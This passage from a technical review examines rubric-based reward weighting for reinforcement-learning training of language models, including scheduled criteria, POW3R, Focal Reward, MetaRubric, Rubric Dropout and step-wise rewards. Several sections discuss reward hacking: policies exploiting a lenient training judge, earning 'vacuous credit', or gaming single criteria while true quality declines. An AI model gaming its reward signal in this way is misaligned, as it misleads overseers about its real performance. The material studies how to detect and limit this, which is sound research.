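| 1 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 300 | 150 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 1,200 | 600 |

If an answer beats six of the other seven on the newer of two criteria and two of the seven on the older one, its reward is 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 2/7, or 0.57. The group's mean reward is always 0.5 because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The method uses Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the mean, or 0.07.

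With yes-or-no verdicts, a saturated criterion drops out of the advantages. With win rates, it keeps contributing because the judge must still choose a winner in each pairwise comparison. That contribution may reflect finer differences in quality, or only noise and the judge's biases. Win rates also take more computation, since comparing each pair of eight answers once requires 28 comparisons per criterion, or 364 per prompt when all 13 criteria are active.

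For fiction, the list starts with whether the story follows the prompt, followed by plot, character and tension, then style, and finally originality. Training adds a criterion every 100 steps and lasts 1,300 steps on 200 synthetic prompts. The HealthBench version has 13 general medical criteria, adds one every 50 steps and ends after 650 steps.

### Results in fiction and health

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred those from the trained Qwen3-4B to those from the untrained one 70.5 per cent of the time. On narrower questions, such as which story was more coherent or more creative, the trained model won between 61.5 and 66.5 per cent of the time. The annotators did not see stories from a policy trained on a fixed rubric.

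GPT-5.2 made that comparison on FictionBench, a set of story prompts. There the scheduled policy beat the untrained model 73.9 per cent of the time, against 57.5 per cent for a policy trained with Rubrics as Rewards, the fixed-rubric method of Gunjal and colleagues. On a second writing benchmark, Creative Writing v3, the scheduled policy's win rate was 7.5 to 11.5 points higher, depending on which of three judges compared the stories.

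On HealthBench, the method raised the score by 14.6 per cent over the untrained model, and by 25.4 per cent on the consensus subset, whose criteria several medical professionals had validated. Rubrics as Rewards gained 8.3 and 7.5 per cent with general criteria, and 13.5 and 10.5 per cent with HealthBench's own rubrics for each prompt. The method's fixed list of 13 general criteria therefore did at least as well as rubrics written for each conversation.

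The scheduled policy was also still improving after 1,000 steps, while the fixed-rubric policy levelled off within a few hundred. The scheduled policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, ended at 93 per cent of its starting value, against 73 per cent under the fixed rubric. Compared with the untrained model, the scheduled policy repeated phrases less in its stories, and the fixed-rubric policy repeated them more.

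### Schedule or pairwise comparison?

The full method differs from Rubrics as Rewards in its schedule and its pairwise comparisons. Motwani and colleagues also trained policies with only one of these. The first two columns give win rates, judged by GPT-5.2, against the untrained model, and the last two give the percentage gain over that model.

| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | HealthBench | Consensus subset |
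|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all criteria from the start | 57.5 | 61.1 | +8.3 | +7.5 |
| Absolute scores, schedule | 55.7 | 61.4 | +13.4 | +23.9 |
| Pairwise, all criteria from the start | 69.6 | 68.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Pairwise, schedule | 73.9 | 69.3 | +14.6 | +25.4 |

In the fiction experiments, the schedule had no measurable effect with absolute scores. With pairwise comparisons, it added 4.3 points on FictionBench and 1.1 on Creative Writing v3. It lowered the score on a third writing benchmark, LechMazur, from 82.0 to 80.9. Pairwise comparison added 12 points on FictionBench without the schedule and 18 with it. FictionBench uses only 40 pairs of stories per evaluation, so the small sample alone allows an error of up to about seven points in each win rate, and the ablations include no measure of spread. The fiction experiments are therefore weak evidence for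 the schedule, though they are good evidence for pairwise comparison.

The schedule does better on the Creative Writing v3 Elo ratings, which take the size of each win into account. It raised the rating from 1,195 to 1,577 with pairwise comparisons and from 1,210 to 1,357 with absolute scores. Entropy also fell faster without the schedule, to 83 per cent of its starting value within 300 steps.

In health, by contrast, the schedule alone accounts for most of the improvement over the fixed rubric, and pairwise comparison adds only one or two points. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to verify, so absolute scores already rank the answers well. But in their version of Rubrics as Rewards the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score, while the scheduled method grades each criterion separately. Some of the improvement in health may therefore come from separate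 grading. A run that graded all 13 criteria separately with constant weights would show how much, but the paper does not describe one.

Three further variants bear on the schedule:

- Dropping criteria at random from the fixed rubric, which also makes the target move, raised the FictionBench win rate from 57.5 to 65.7 per cent but lowered the one on Creative Writing v3 from 61.1 to 55.4.
- Removing the rule that gives the newest criterion half the weight cost the full method 1.8 points on FictionBench and 3.2 on Creative Writing v3.
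- Adding a KL penalty cut the FictionBench win rate to 50.5 per cent, no better than the untrained model.

### Order, interval and forgetting

Motwani and colleagues tried three random orders of the fiction criteria. The three runs scored 73.9, 79.6 and 81.0 per cent on FictionBench, at least as good as the planned order, and the researchers conclude that the gains don't depend on any particular sequence. On Creative Writing v3 they scored 51.4, 62.1 and 72.1 per cent, against 69.3 for the planned order, and the run with the lowest win rate had the highest Elo rating, 1,638. Either the order matters a good deal or the measurements are very noisy, and one run per order isn't enough to show which. The results give no reason to think that the planned progression from basics to style is better than a random one.

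The 100-step interval comes from the single-criterion experiment, where overall quality peaked at about step 100. The paper reports no fiction runs of the full method with a shorter or longer interval, and it gives no evidence for the 50-step interval it uses on HealthBench.

The paper also doesn't test directly for forgetting. The earlier criteria keep half the weight so that the policy doesn't lose what it has learned, but the paper doesn't track each criterion's score after the next one is added. Human annotators still preferred the finished policy to the untrained one on following the prompt (65.0 per cent) and on coherence (61.5 per cent), two of the earliest subjects. Performance on these therefore didn't fall below the starting level, but it may have declined from an earlier peak.

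### Recent is not the same as important

The schedule weights each criterion by when it was added, which may not match how much it matters. The table applies these weights to the yes-or-no verdicts from the fever example, adding the criterion for urgent care first, then those for warning signs, the thermometer and feeding. None of these criteria covers the unsafe medicine in answer C.

| Newest criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
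|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning signs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Thermometer | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feeding | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 |

Answer B, which never tells the parent to go to urgent care, rises from last place to second. This is harmless as long as the policy has learned to always recommend urgent care, because it then produces no answers like B. If the policy starts to omit the recommendation, a penalty of one sixth may be too small to correct it.

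The HealthBench list raises the same concern. Factual correctness and avoiding harmful advice come first and clarity comes last, so in the final 50 steps clarity has twelve times the weight of either. Over the whole of training, however, factual correctness receives about 20 per cent of the weight, avoiding harmful advice 12 per cent and clarity 4 per cent.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, favours the early criteria even more. For fiction, it follows a cosine curve over the 1,300 steps. If the curve ends at zero, as is usual, the rate is below 2 per cent of its peak when originality is introduced at step 1,200. Training on the last criteria is then unlikely to add much to what the policy has learned, or to undo it. A designer who wants these criteria to have more effect would need to keep the learning rate up, and would then have more reason to protect the critical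 criteria, for example by making them veto items throughout.

### Rubicon's training phases

Rubicon, the training framework with a veto against reward hacking, also works in stages, but it changes the tasks as well as the criteria. The first phase trains the policy to follow instructions, using constraints that a program can check and fixed rubrics. The second trains it on open-ended, social and creative tasks, using rubrics based on reference answers or criteria written for each prompt. Between phases, the researchers filter the data again and adjust its mix.

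Huang and colleagues chose this order because of a conflict they call the seesaw effect. A policy trained only on creativity and empathy lost 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, both of which test instruction following. A policy trained only on instruction following lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, which tests emotional intelligence. They also say that training on both kinds of task together often reduced overall performance, but give no figures.

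The finished model kept more of its ability to follow instructions than the creativity-only one. It lost 1.9 points on IFEval and gained 4.5 on Collie. This fits the idea that instruction-following learned first survives later creative training. But the creativity-only run had no instruction data, so the advantage could come from including such data in any order. The comparison lacks a joint run on the same data, which would test this. Huang and colleagues describe the staging as a pragmatic measure and not a definitive solution.

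*Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did compare staged with joint training, but it ordered tasks rather than rubric weights. It measured how training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one task changed its accuracy on the others, then used these measurements to predict the best order: programming, mathematics, general questions and creative writing. This order is much like Rubicon's. Staged training beat joint training by 6.2 per cent on average. On general questions, the model answered 52.2 per cent correctly after staged training and 48.8 per cent after joint training. These results make Rubicon's order more plausible, but provide little evidence about changing the weights within one rubric.

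### Other tests of staged criteria

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme schedule on HealthBench in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. They sorted the criteria into five classes and trained on one class at a time, giving the others no weight. The order was completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. They compared this with training on an ordinary weighted sum for the same number of updates. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over five seeds.

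| Policy | Weighted sum | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

This comparison isolates the schedule's effect better than the fiction experiments do, because both methods use absolute scores and take the same number of steps. The gains are consistent but small, between 1.1 and 2.6 points. Their certainty is less clear, because the paper puts the standard errors between 0.08 and 0.18 points but then gives 1.67 for the largest model, which would make that model's gain doubtful. Three different orders gave visibly different results, so the order seems to matter here.

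Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to variance. Averaging the classes smooths out differences between answers, and they measured a variance of 0.10 for the weighted sum, against 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any uniform shrinking of those differences. A likelier explanation is that when training uses one class at a time, a high score in one class can't make up for a low score in another.

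Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuCL*, tested a gradual change of weights on questions about images. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer 2,000 questions before training, then sorted six general criteria by how often it met them. This gave four easy criteria, such as picking out the relevant part of the image, and two hard ones (coherent steps and conclusions grounded in visual evidence). The correct final answer always supplies 70 per cent of the reward. At first, the rest comes only from the easy criteria. Once the policy has scored at least 0.9 on these for 20 steps in a row, weight moves to the hard criteria along a curve fixed in advance.

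| Reward | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.2 |
| Final answer only | 57.1 |
| Equal weights | 57.6 |
| Straight-line ramp | 58.4 |
| S-shaped ramp | 60.1 |

The S-shaped ramp did best, but the evidence that the straight ramp beats equal weights is weaker than the reported averages suggest. On the three benchmarks of general visual reasoning, the paper reports an average of 59.3 for equal weights, but the individual scores average 60.9, about the same as the straight ramp's 60.8. If the same error affects the average over all seven benchmarks, the correct figure for equal weights is about 58.2. Small changes in timing also had large effects. When the policy needed only ten good steps in a row to start the ramp, the average fell from 60.1 to 57.8, a larger drop than the difference between the two ramps. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences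 are probably noise.

Chen and colleagues argue for starting with easy criteria because rare successes give a noisy signal. For a criterion that the policy meets with probability $p$, the verdict's standard deviation divided by its mean is $\sqrt{1/p-1}$, which is 0.33 at $p=0.9$ and 3 at $p=0.1$. However, under GRPO, a criterion that one answer in eight meets gives as strong an update as one that seven in eight meet. The better argument for their order is that the hard criteria depend on the easy ones, since a policy can't ground its reasoning in a part of the image it hasn't found.

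### Can a timetable fit the policy?

Evidence from rubrics that change during training supports the idea that sequence matters. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises its criteria in response to the policy's errors. Training again from the start with the final rubric recovered only 5.0 per cent of the method's gain in one comparison and 20.7 per cent in another, possibly because criteria written for a late policy's errors are of little use in training an early one.

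The same result is evidence against a fixed timetable, because those revisions were made in response to what the policy was doing. Tian and colleagues tracked when each original criterion first became saturated. Some did so early, and others followed at a faster rate later in training. An interval of 100 steps will be too long for some criteria and too short for others, and the right length may change with another model or dataset.

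The advantage of a fixed schedule is simplicity. The designer can state it in one line and repeat it exactly, and it needs no measurements during training that a noisy judge could distort. Motwani and colleagues propose, among other improvements, replacing their uniform interval with automatic detection of when each criterion stops helping.

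## Weights that follow the policy's current failures

Adaptive weights can change when a policy learns a criterion sooner or later than the designer expected. Setting them well requires distinguishing how much a criterion matters in a finished answer from how much the policy can learn from it now. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy already meets many important criteria or can't yet meet them, and that the criteria on which its answers differ don't always have the largest weights.

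### Which criteria separate the answers

Suppose $k$ of the eight answers in a group meet a criterion that has a share $w$ of the total weight. Subtracting the group's mean leaves $w(1-k/8)$ for an answer that meets the criterion and $-wk/8$ for one that misses it. If all eight meet it or none do, each answer is left with zero. The criterion separates the answers most when four meet it.

| Answers that meet the criterion | 0 or 8 | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
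|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers it separates, out of 28 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Variance of the verdicts | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that meet the criterion.

GRPO treats a criterion that every answer meets the same as one that every answer fails, although the first needs no more work and the second may be the policy's worst fault. Raising the weight of the failed criterion doesn't help, because its score is zero for every answer. The policy first has to produce an answer that meets it. *RuACT* (2026) works on such inactive criteria, using guidance from a teacher model and refined "child" criteria.

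### Policy-aware rubric rewards

The method of Tyagi and colleagues, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria that currently separate the policy's answers. *RuACT* includes a simplified version of it for comparison:

$$\hat p_j=\frac1G\sum_i g_{i,j},\qquad R_i=\frac{\sum_j \tilde w_j\,g_{i,j}}{\sum_j \tilde w_j}$$

Here $g_{i,j}$ is 1 if answer $i$ complies with criterion $j$, $\hat p_j$ is the share of the $G$ answers that comply, and $\tilde w_j$ is the designer's weight adjusted for the variance of the verdicts. If a criterion describes a fault, an answer complies by avoiding it. A criterion keeps its original weight if all the answers pass it or all fail it. This version uses only the current group's verdicts. The full method also preserves the balance between categories of criteria, and evaluation still uses the designer's weights.

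POW3R boosts a criterion when the answers are evenly split on it. Normalising each criterion separately does nearly the opposite, because it boosts a criterion when nearly all the answers agree on it.

Tyagi and colleagues trained three policies on two datasets, one with images and one with text only. POW3R beat GRPO with fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. It also improved strict completion, the share of prompts for which the answer meets every required criterion. In an outside test with Qwen3.5-4B, Yazdani and colleagues found a smaller benefit, an average gain of 0.9 points over ordinary GRPO, from a single training run of each method.

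### Focal Reward

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, base the weights on how much room for improvement a criterion has left. Their judge compares the answers in pairs and scores each answer from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The program first calculates a reward $R_i$ for each answer from its wins and losses under the designer's weights. It then estimates how close criterion $k$ is to saturation:

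$$P_k=\frac{1}{10}\sum_i \rho_i\,\bar s_{i,k},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/T}}$$

where $\bar s_{i,k}$ is the average score of answer $i$ on the criterion. The factor $\rho_i$ gives better answers more influence on the estimate, and a larger $T$ makes that influence more even. The new weight is

$$w_k^{\text{focal}}\;\propto\;w_k\,(1-P_k+\varepsilon)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma=2$ and a small constant $\varepsilon$, rescaled so that the total weight stays the same. If two criteria start with equal weights and have $P$ at 0.8 and 0.4, the second ends up with about nine times the weight of the first, since $(0.6/0.2)^2=9$. The program then recalculates the rewards from the same scores, so it needs no further judging.

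The table gives average scores over six benchmarks. The score for fixed weights is the better of two results, one with equal weights and one with weights chosen by GPT-4o. Focal Reward was run starting from each of these sets of weights, and the table shows its better result.

| Policy | Veto | Fixed weights | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
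| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.4 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

The version that starts from GPT-4o's weights beat both fixed weightings on every benchmark with every policy. The results don't show how much scores varied across training runs, but winning all 18 comparisons is unlikely to be chance.

In the ablations, focal weights helped only when they were updated during training. On the four general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.1 with equal fixed weights, 46.0 with focal weights frozen at their initial values, and 48.6 with the full method. The average fell to 46.7 when saturation was estimated from all answers equally instead of favouring the better ones. One possible reason is that a few bad answers can lower a criterion's average even when the policy's better answers already meet it.

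Huang and colleagues also sorted criteria by how well the untrained model scored on them. Compared with fixed weights, Focal Reward raised the pass rate on hard criteria by 5 to 10 points, depending on the policy and subject. On easy criteria, the change was between −0.4 and +0.8 points. The answers were also shorter, by about 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, which saved more computation than Focal Reward added.

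### Credit for missing content

A criterion can also look saturated because the judge passes answers that don't meet it. In one example from *MetaRubric*, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it. *MetaRubric* calls a high score on a criterion "vacuous credit" when the information or action the criterion requires is absent.

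To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers from the paper's training runs that had earned credit for a criterion. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion but keep the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini, a common choice of training judge, still passed 82.0 per cent of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini passed 93.1 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini passed 95.0 per cent. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the pass rates, but by much less than it should have.

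One such error can reverse an update. Suppose the judge credits answer B in the fever group with recommending urgent care because it mentions that fever in a baby can be serious. B's reward rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and its advantage from −0.86 to 0.94. The advantage of answer D, which does send the parent to urgent care, drops from 0.12 to −0.47, so training now discourages D.

MetaRubric limits this by asking the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the available evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

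$$\rho_k=\min\left(u_k^{\text{sat}},\,u_k^{\text{cov}},\,u_k^{\text{sup}}\right)$$

If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content, its credit is 0.1. For a rubric without penalties, the rubric reward is then

$$R^{\text{rub}}=\min\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k\rho_k}{\sum_k w_k},\;U\right)\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

where $U$ measures how well the evidence supports the answer as a whole and $Q$ is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with an average credit of 0.8 but with $U=0.5$ and $Q=0.6$ gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

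This cap has a weakness because one judge supplies all three scores, and a judge that overlooks a missing question may also mark it as present. On most of its tasks, MetaRubric adds a check that doesn't rely on the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts the answer should contain. The test leaves out questions that the model gets right without seeing the answer. Removing the evidence checks but keeping this test lowered the score by 1.2 points on the HealthBench-Hard benchmark and 2.6 points on MMOral-OPG, which has questions about dental X-rays.

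### MetaRubric's weight update

MetaRubric keeps the weights fixed during a stage of training and changes them between stages. Errors on a single criterion written for one prompt are too rare to guide its weight, so the method pools criteria into groups. A group contains criteria of the same severity (nice-to-have, should-have, must-have or contraindication) that respond in the same way when one fact in the prompt changes, such as the patient's age. The weight of a criterion in group $g$ with severity $h$ is

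$$w_k=\omega_h\,e^{\tau_g},\qquad \tau_g\leftarrow\tau_g+\eta\,(L_g-\bar L)$$

where $\omega_h$ is the base weight for the severity, $L_g$ the group's recent failure rate, $\bar L$ the mean failure rate and $\eta$ the step size. Groups that fail more often than average gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose the base weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and $\eta=1$. If the policy fails 70 per cent of nice-to-have criteria, 10 per cent of must-have ones and 40 per cent on average, then after one stage a nice-to-have criterion's weight rises from 1 to 1.35 and a must-have one's falls from 4 to 2.96. After two such stages the weights would be nearly equal, at 1.82 and 2.20, and after three the nice-to-have criterion would have the larger weight, 2.46 against 1.63. The method therefore bounds each adjustment by the smallest ratio between neighbouring base weights, which is 2 here, and prevents a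 less severe criterion from outweighing a more severe one of the same kind.

MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, by between 6.0 and 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO. The largest gain came with Gemma-e2b, where GRPO did unusually badly, scoring 51.6 per cent against MetaRubric's 72.0. Dr. GRPO, which changes the training algorithm instead of the rubric, scored 70.8 per cent with the same model. With Qwen3-8B, the best alternative of this kind was only 0.2 points behind MetaRubric. Each result comes from one training run.

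MetaRubric also rewrites ambiguous criteria between stages. Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the score by 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 4.4 on MMOral-OPG. The wording mattered more on HealthBench-Hard, and the weights mattered more on MMOral-OPG.

### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, take the opposite approach. They don't concentrate the reward on selected criteria but make sure that no criterion counts at every step. The program removes a random fraction $f$ of the rubric before calculating each group's rewards, always keeping at least three criteria:

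$$r_i=\frac{\sum_j m_j w_j z_{i,j}}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The same reduced rubric applies to all answers in a group so that their rewards are comparable. A new selection is drawn at the next step.

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout adds noise to the update but leaves its average direction unchanged. The noise is greatest for an answer whose lead comes from one heavy criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by five points on a single criterion and another leads by one point on each of five criteria. With $f=0.5$ and independent draws, both keep an average lead of 2.5, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2.5 for the first answer and about 1.1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of tricks that exploit one criterion, but they present this as an intuition,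 not an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers on a different benchmark (HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science). Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8B model on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

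| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. The best scores during training were much closer than the late scores, at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with 50 per cent dropout for the 8B model in medicine, and 67.5 and 69.8 in science. A developer who can afford a strong judge to choose a checkpoint would therefore get much of the benefit by stopping early. At 60 per cent dropout, the late score in medicine was slightly lower than without dropout.

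Duplicate criteria weaken independent dropout. If a rubric states one requirement in three criteria and the program drops each with probability 0.5, it drops all three together only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops whole groups. It outperformed independent dropout in both subjects at every model size.

Yang and colleagues also ran POW3R with its published settings on the 8B medical task. The stronger judge gave it a late score of 27.0 per cent, compared with 28.2 per cent for the untreated run, and it scored lower at every matched checkpoint. With POW3R, 42.2 per cent of all criteria were passed by the training judge but rejected by the stronger judge, compared with 40.4 per cent in the untreated run.

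POW3R's best checkpoint scored 31.0, so its score also fell late in training. Tyagi, who led the work on POW3R, also co-wrote *Rubric Dropout*, which makes a careless reproduction less likely. Yang and colleagues suspect that weighting by variance puts the most optimization pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. The difference is small and comes from one run, but it is a reason to be cautious about gains measured only by the training judge.

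### Replacing exhausted criteria

Some systems rewrite the rubric as the policy improves. In RARE, Tian and colleagues replace a criterion only when every answer in the group gets full marks on it. They keep criteria that every answer fails, since these may point to a real weakness. A language model writes the new criteria based on differences between the answers that the rest of the rubric misses. The judge then scores the same answers on the new criteria before the policy is updated.

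With Qwen3-4B writing video scripts, fixed rubrics for each prompt gave an average score of 72.0 over four seeds. Criteria that targeted observed flaws raised the average to 75.8, and criteria that described desired qualities raised it to 74.0. Tian and colleagues also tested a version that revises one rubric shared by many prompts. They continued training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the old rubric and once with the revised one, which isolates the effect of the revision well. The revised rubric gave better final scores on all three types of video.

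When RARE replaces a criterion, the new one gets the old one's maximum score. A check for a minor flaw can therefore be worth as many points as the major requirement it replaced, which no longer earns any reward. Tian and colleagues report that later scripts still largely satisfied the earlier requirements.

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model that edits the rubric a memory of earlier training. Before each edit, the model retrieves recent summaries and records of similar problems to check whether a fix has failed before or whether the policy has mastered the easier requirements. It can then close a loophole, raise the standard or leave the rubric alone. The best version scored 41.6 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, against 38.8 for the strongest competing method, and 36.0 on HealthBench, against 33.0. The reported spread comes from testing one trained policy five times, so it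 doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, which alternates between training a model to answer prompts and training the same model to write rubrics, while a separate judge stays fixed. In a trial that switched roles on a fixed schedule, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 32 per cent at step 200 to 44 per cent at step 1,000. RACE instead switches when too many groups have high and nearly equal rewards. It also leaves uninformative groups out of the policy's updates. If the answers in such a group are nearly alike, RACE discards the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the problem and saves a pair of the answers for training the rubric writer.

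Chen and colleagues report better results than the strongest fixed timetable on all eight tasks. But the rubric writer is rewarded for separating the saved pair in the order the old rubric gave. If the old rubric scored all the answers equally, a tie-breaking rule sets that order, and the writer learns an arbitrary preference for one answer.

### When following failures goes wrong

Adaptive weights can weaken a critical criterion just because the policy usually meets it. In the original fever group, three of the four answers send the parent to urgent care, but only two cover the thermometer and two cover feeding. The table applies simple forms of the three weighting rules to that group. The first multiplies each weight by the variance of the verdicts, the second uses Focal Reward's formula with a plain average over the answers, and the third makes one MetaRubric update with $\eta=1$, pooling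 the thermometer and the warning signs.

| Weights | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Variance | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Focal Reward | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| MetaRubric | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

All three rules break the tie between A and B in favour of B, which never mentions urgent care. Focal Reward's formula also puts B above D. The error partly corrects itself, because urgent care regains weight once more answers omit it. But the policy may then settle at a failure rate that is acceptable for feeding advice and much too high for urgent care. Dropout has a similar problem, because it would remove one of the four fever criteria at each step. Urgent care would not count in a quarter of the steps, and in those steps B would get 1.0 and A would get zero.

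MetaRubric has the most explicit protection. Its severity order keeps urgent care above each lesser criterion of the same kind, although several lesser ones together can still outweigh it, as they do in the table. Its ablations freeze all the weights and do not test the order or the bound separately. Huang and colleagues checked that easy criteria held up, but grouped criteria by difficulty, not importance. The best evidence against the objection is POW3R's gain in strict completion, since a policy that neglected a required criterion would do worse on that measure.

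If the judge's verdicts are correct, a criterion that no answer can meet does little harm, because it adds zero to every reward whatever its weight. But if the judge wrongly passes 5 per cent of answers, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one mistaken pass. With one pass in eight, Focal Reward's formula (again with a plain average) multiplies the criterion's weight by 0.77, compared with 0.25 for a criterion that half the answers meet. Relative to that second criterion, the mistake therefore counts about three times as much as the designer's weights imply. Weighting by variance instead reduces the influence of isolated mistakes.

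Weighting criteria by variance also fails when the judge's verdicts are noisy. If a criterion is so vague that the verdicts are no better than coin tosses, about half the answers will pass, and the criterion will get the largest boost. A designer can find such criteria by having the judge grade the same answers twice, then drop those on which the verdicts often differ. Repeated grading won't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time, as with vacuous credit. Catching those requires a deletion test or a second, stronger judge.

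A designer can also keep critical criteria out of the adaptive part of the reward. If urgent care is a veto item, B gets zero under all three rules in the table, and only the weights of the other criteria change with the policy's failures.

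## Assigning criteria to steps and passages

Even with well-chosen weights and vetoes, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often this would reinforce wrong steps and discourage correct ones. They had a judge check every step in about 1,000 of Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems. The judge found that 18.2 per cent of steps were wrong in solutions with the right final answer, and 49.9 per cent were correct in solutions with the wrong one.

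One remedy is to tie each criterion to the step, passage or phase that decides it and give every token there the same advantage. This is coarser than estimating each token's relevance with a trained model or from the policy's own probabilities, but the judge only has to mark where it found the evidence.

### Two criteria and three steps

Suppose the four answers in the fever example each have three equally long steps, covering the temperature, what to do now, and how to keep the baby comfortable. The rubric has two equally weighted criteria. C1 (seek urgent care) depends on step 2, and V (no unsafe medicine) depends on step 3. As before, answer B omits urgent care and answer C recommends an unsafe medicine.

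If V is an ordinary criterion, A and D meet both criteria while B and C meet one each, so the advantages of A to D are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training then discourages the urgent-care step in C as strongly as the medicine. Normalising each step separately across the group gives different advantages:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
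| Step 2: urgent care | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Step 3: comfort and medicines | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 |

Training now reinforces C's advice to seek urgent care and discourages only its advice on medicines.

### SRaR: a reward for each reasoning step

SRaR, the method of Xie and colleagues, works much like this table. The policy must start each step with a numbered heading. For every rubric item, the judge decides whether the item holds and names the step it concerns. "Suggest" items describe steps that a good solution takes, "bonus" items describe especially elegant ones, and "pitfall" items describe known errors. The suggestions share 0.8 points, the bonuses share 1 and the pitfalls share −1. If there are four suggestions, each one the solution follows adds 0.2 to its step.

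If $d_{k,i}$ is the total for step $k$ of answer $i$, every token $t$ in that step gets the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}+\frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_i$ is the outcome reward, which depends mostly on the final answer and slightly on the format. The mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ cover only the answers in which the judge linked at least one item to step $k$. If all of these answers get the same score on a step, only the outcome reward affects that step's tokens.

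Under this formula, an answer can still inflate its advantage by gaming the rubric, although Xie and colleagues say that keeping the two terms separate prevents this. If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer gets only 0.38 from the outcome term, but a step that scores higher than its seven counterparts can get 2.65 from the rubric term.

GPT-5 wrote the training rubrics for 16,560 mathematics problems by comparing right and wrong solutions. The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, and each group had eight answers. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO, and the whole-answer rubric reward is the method of Gunjal and colleagues.

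| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 58.5 | 61.7 |
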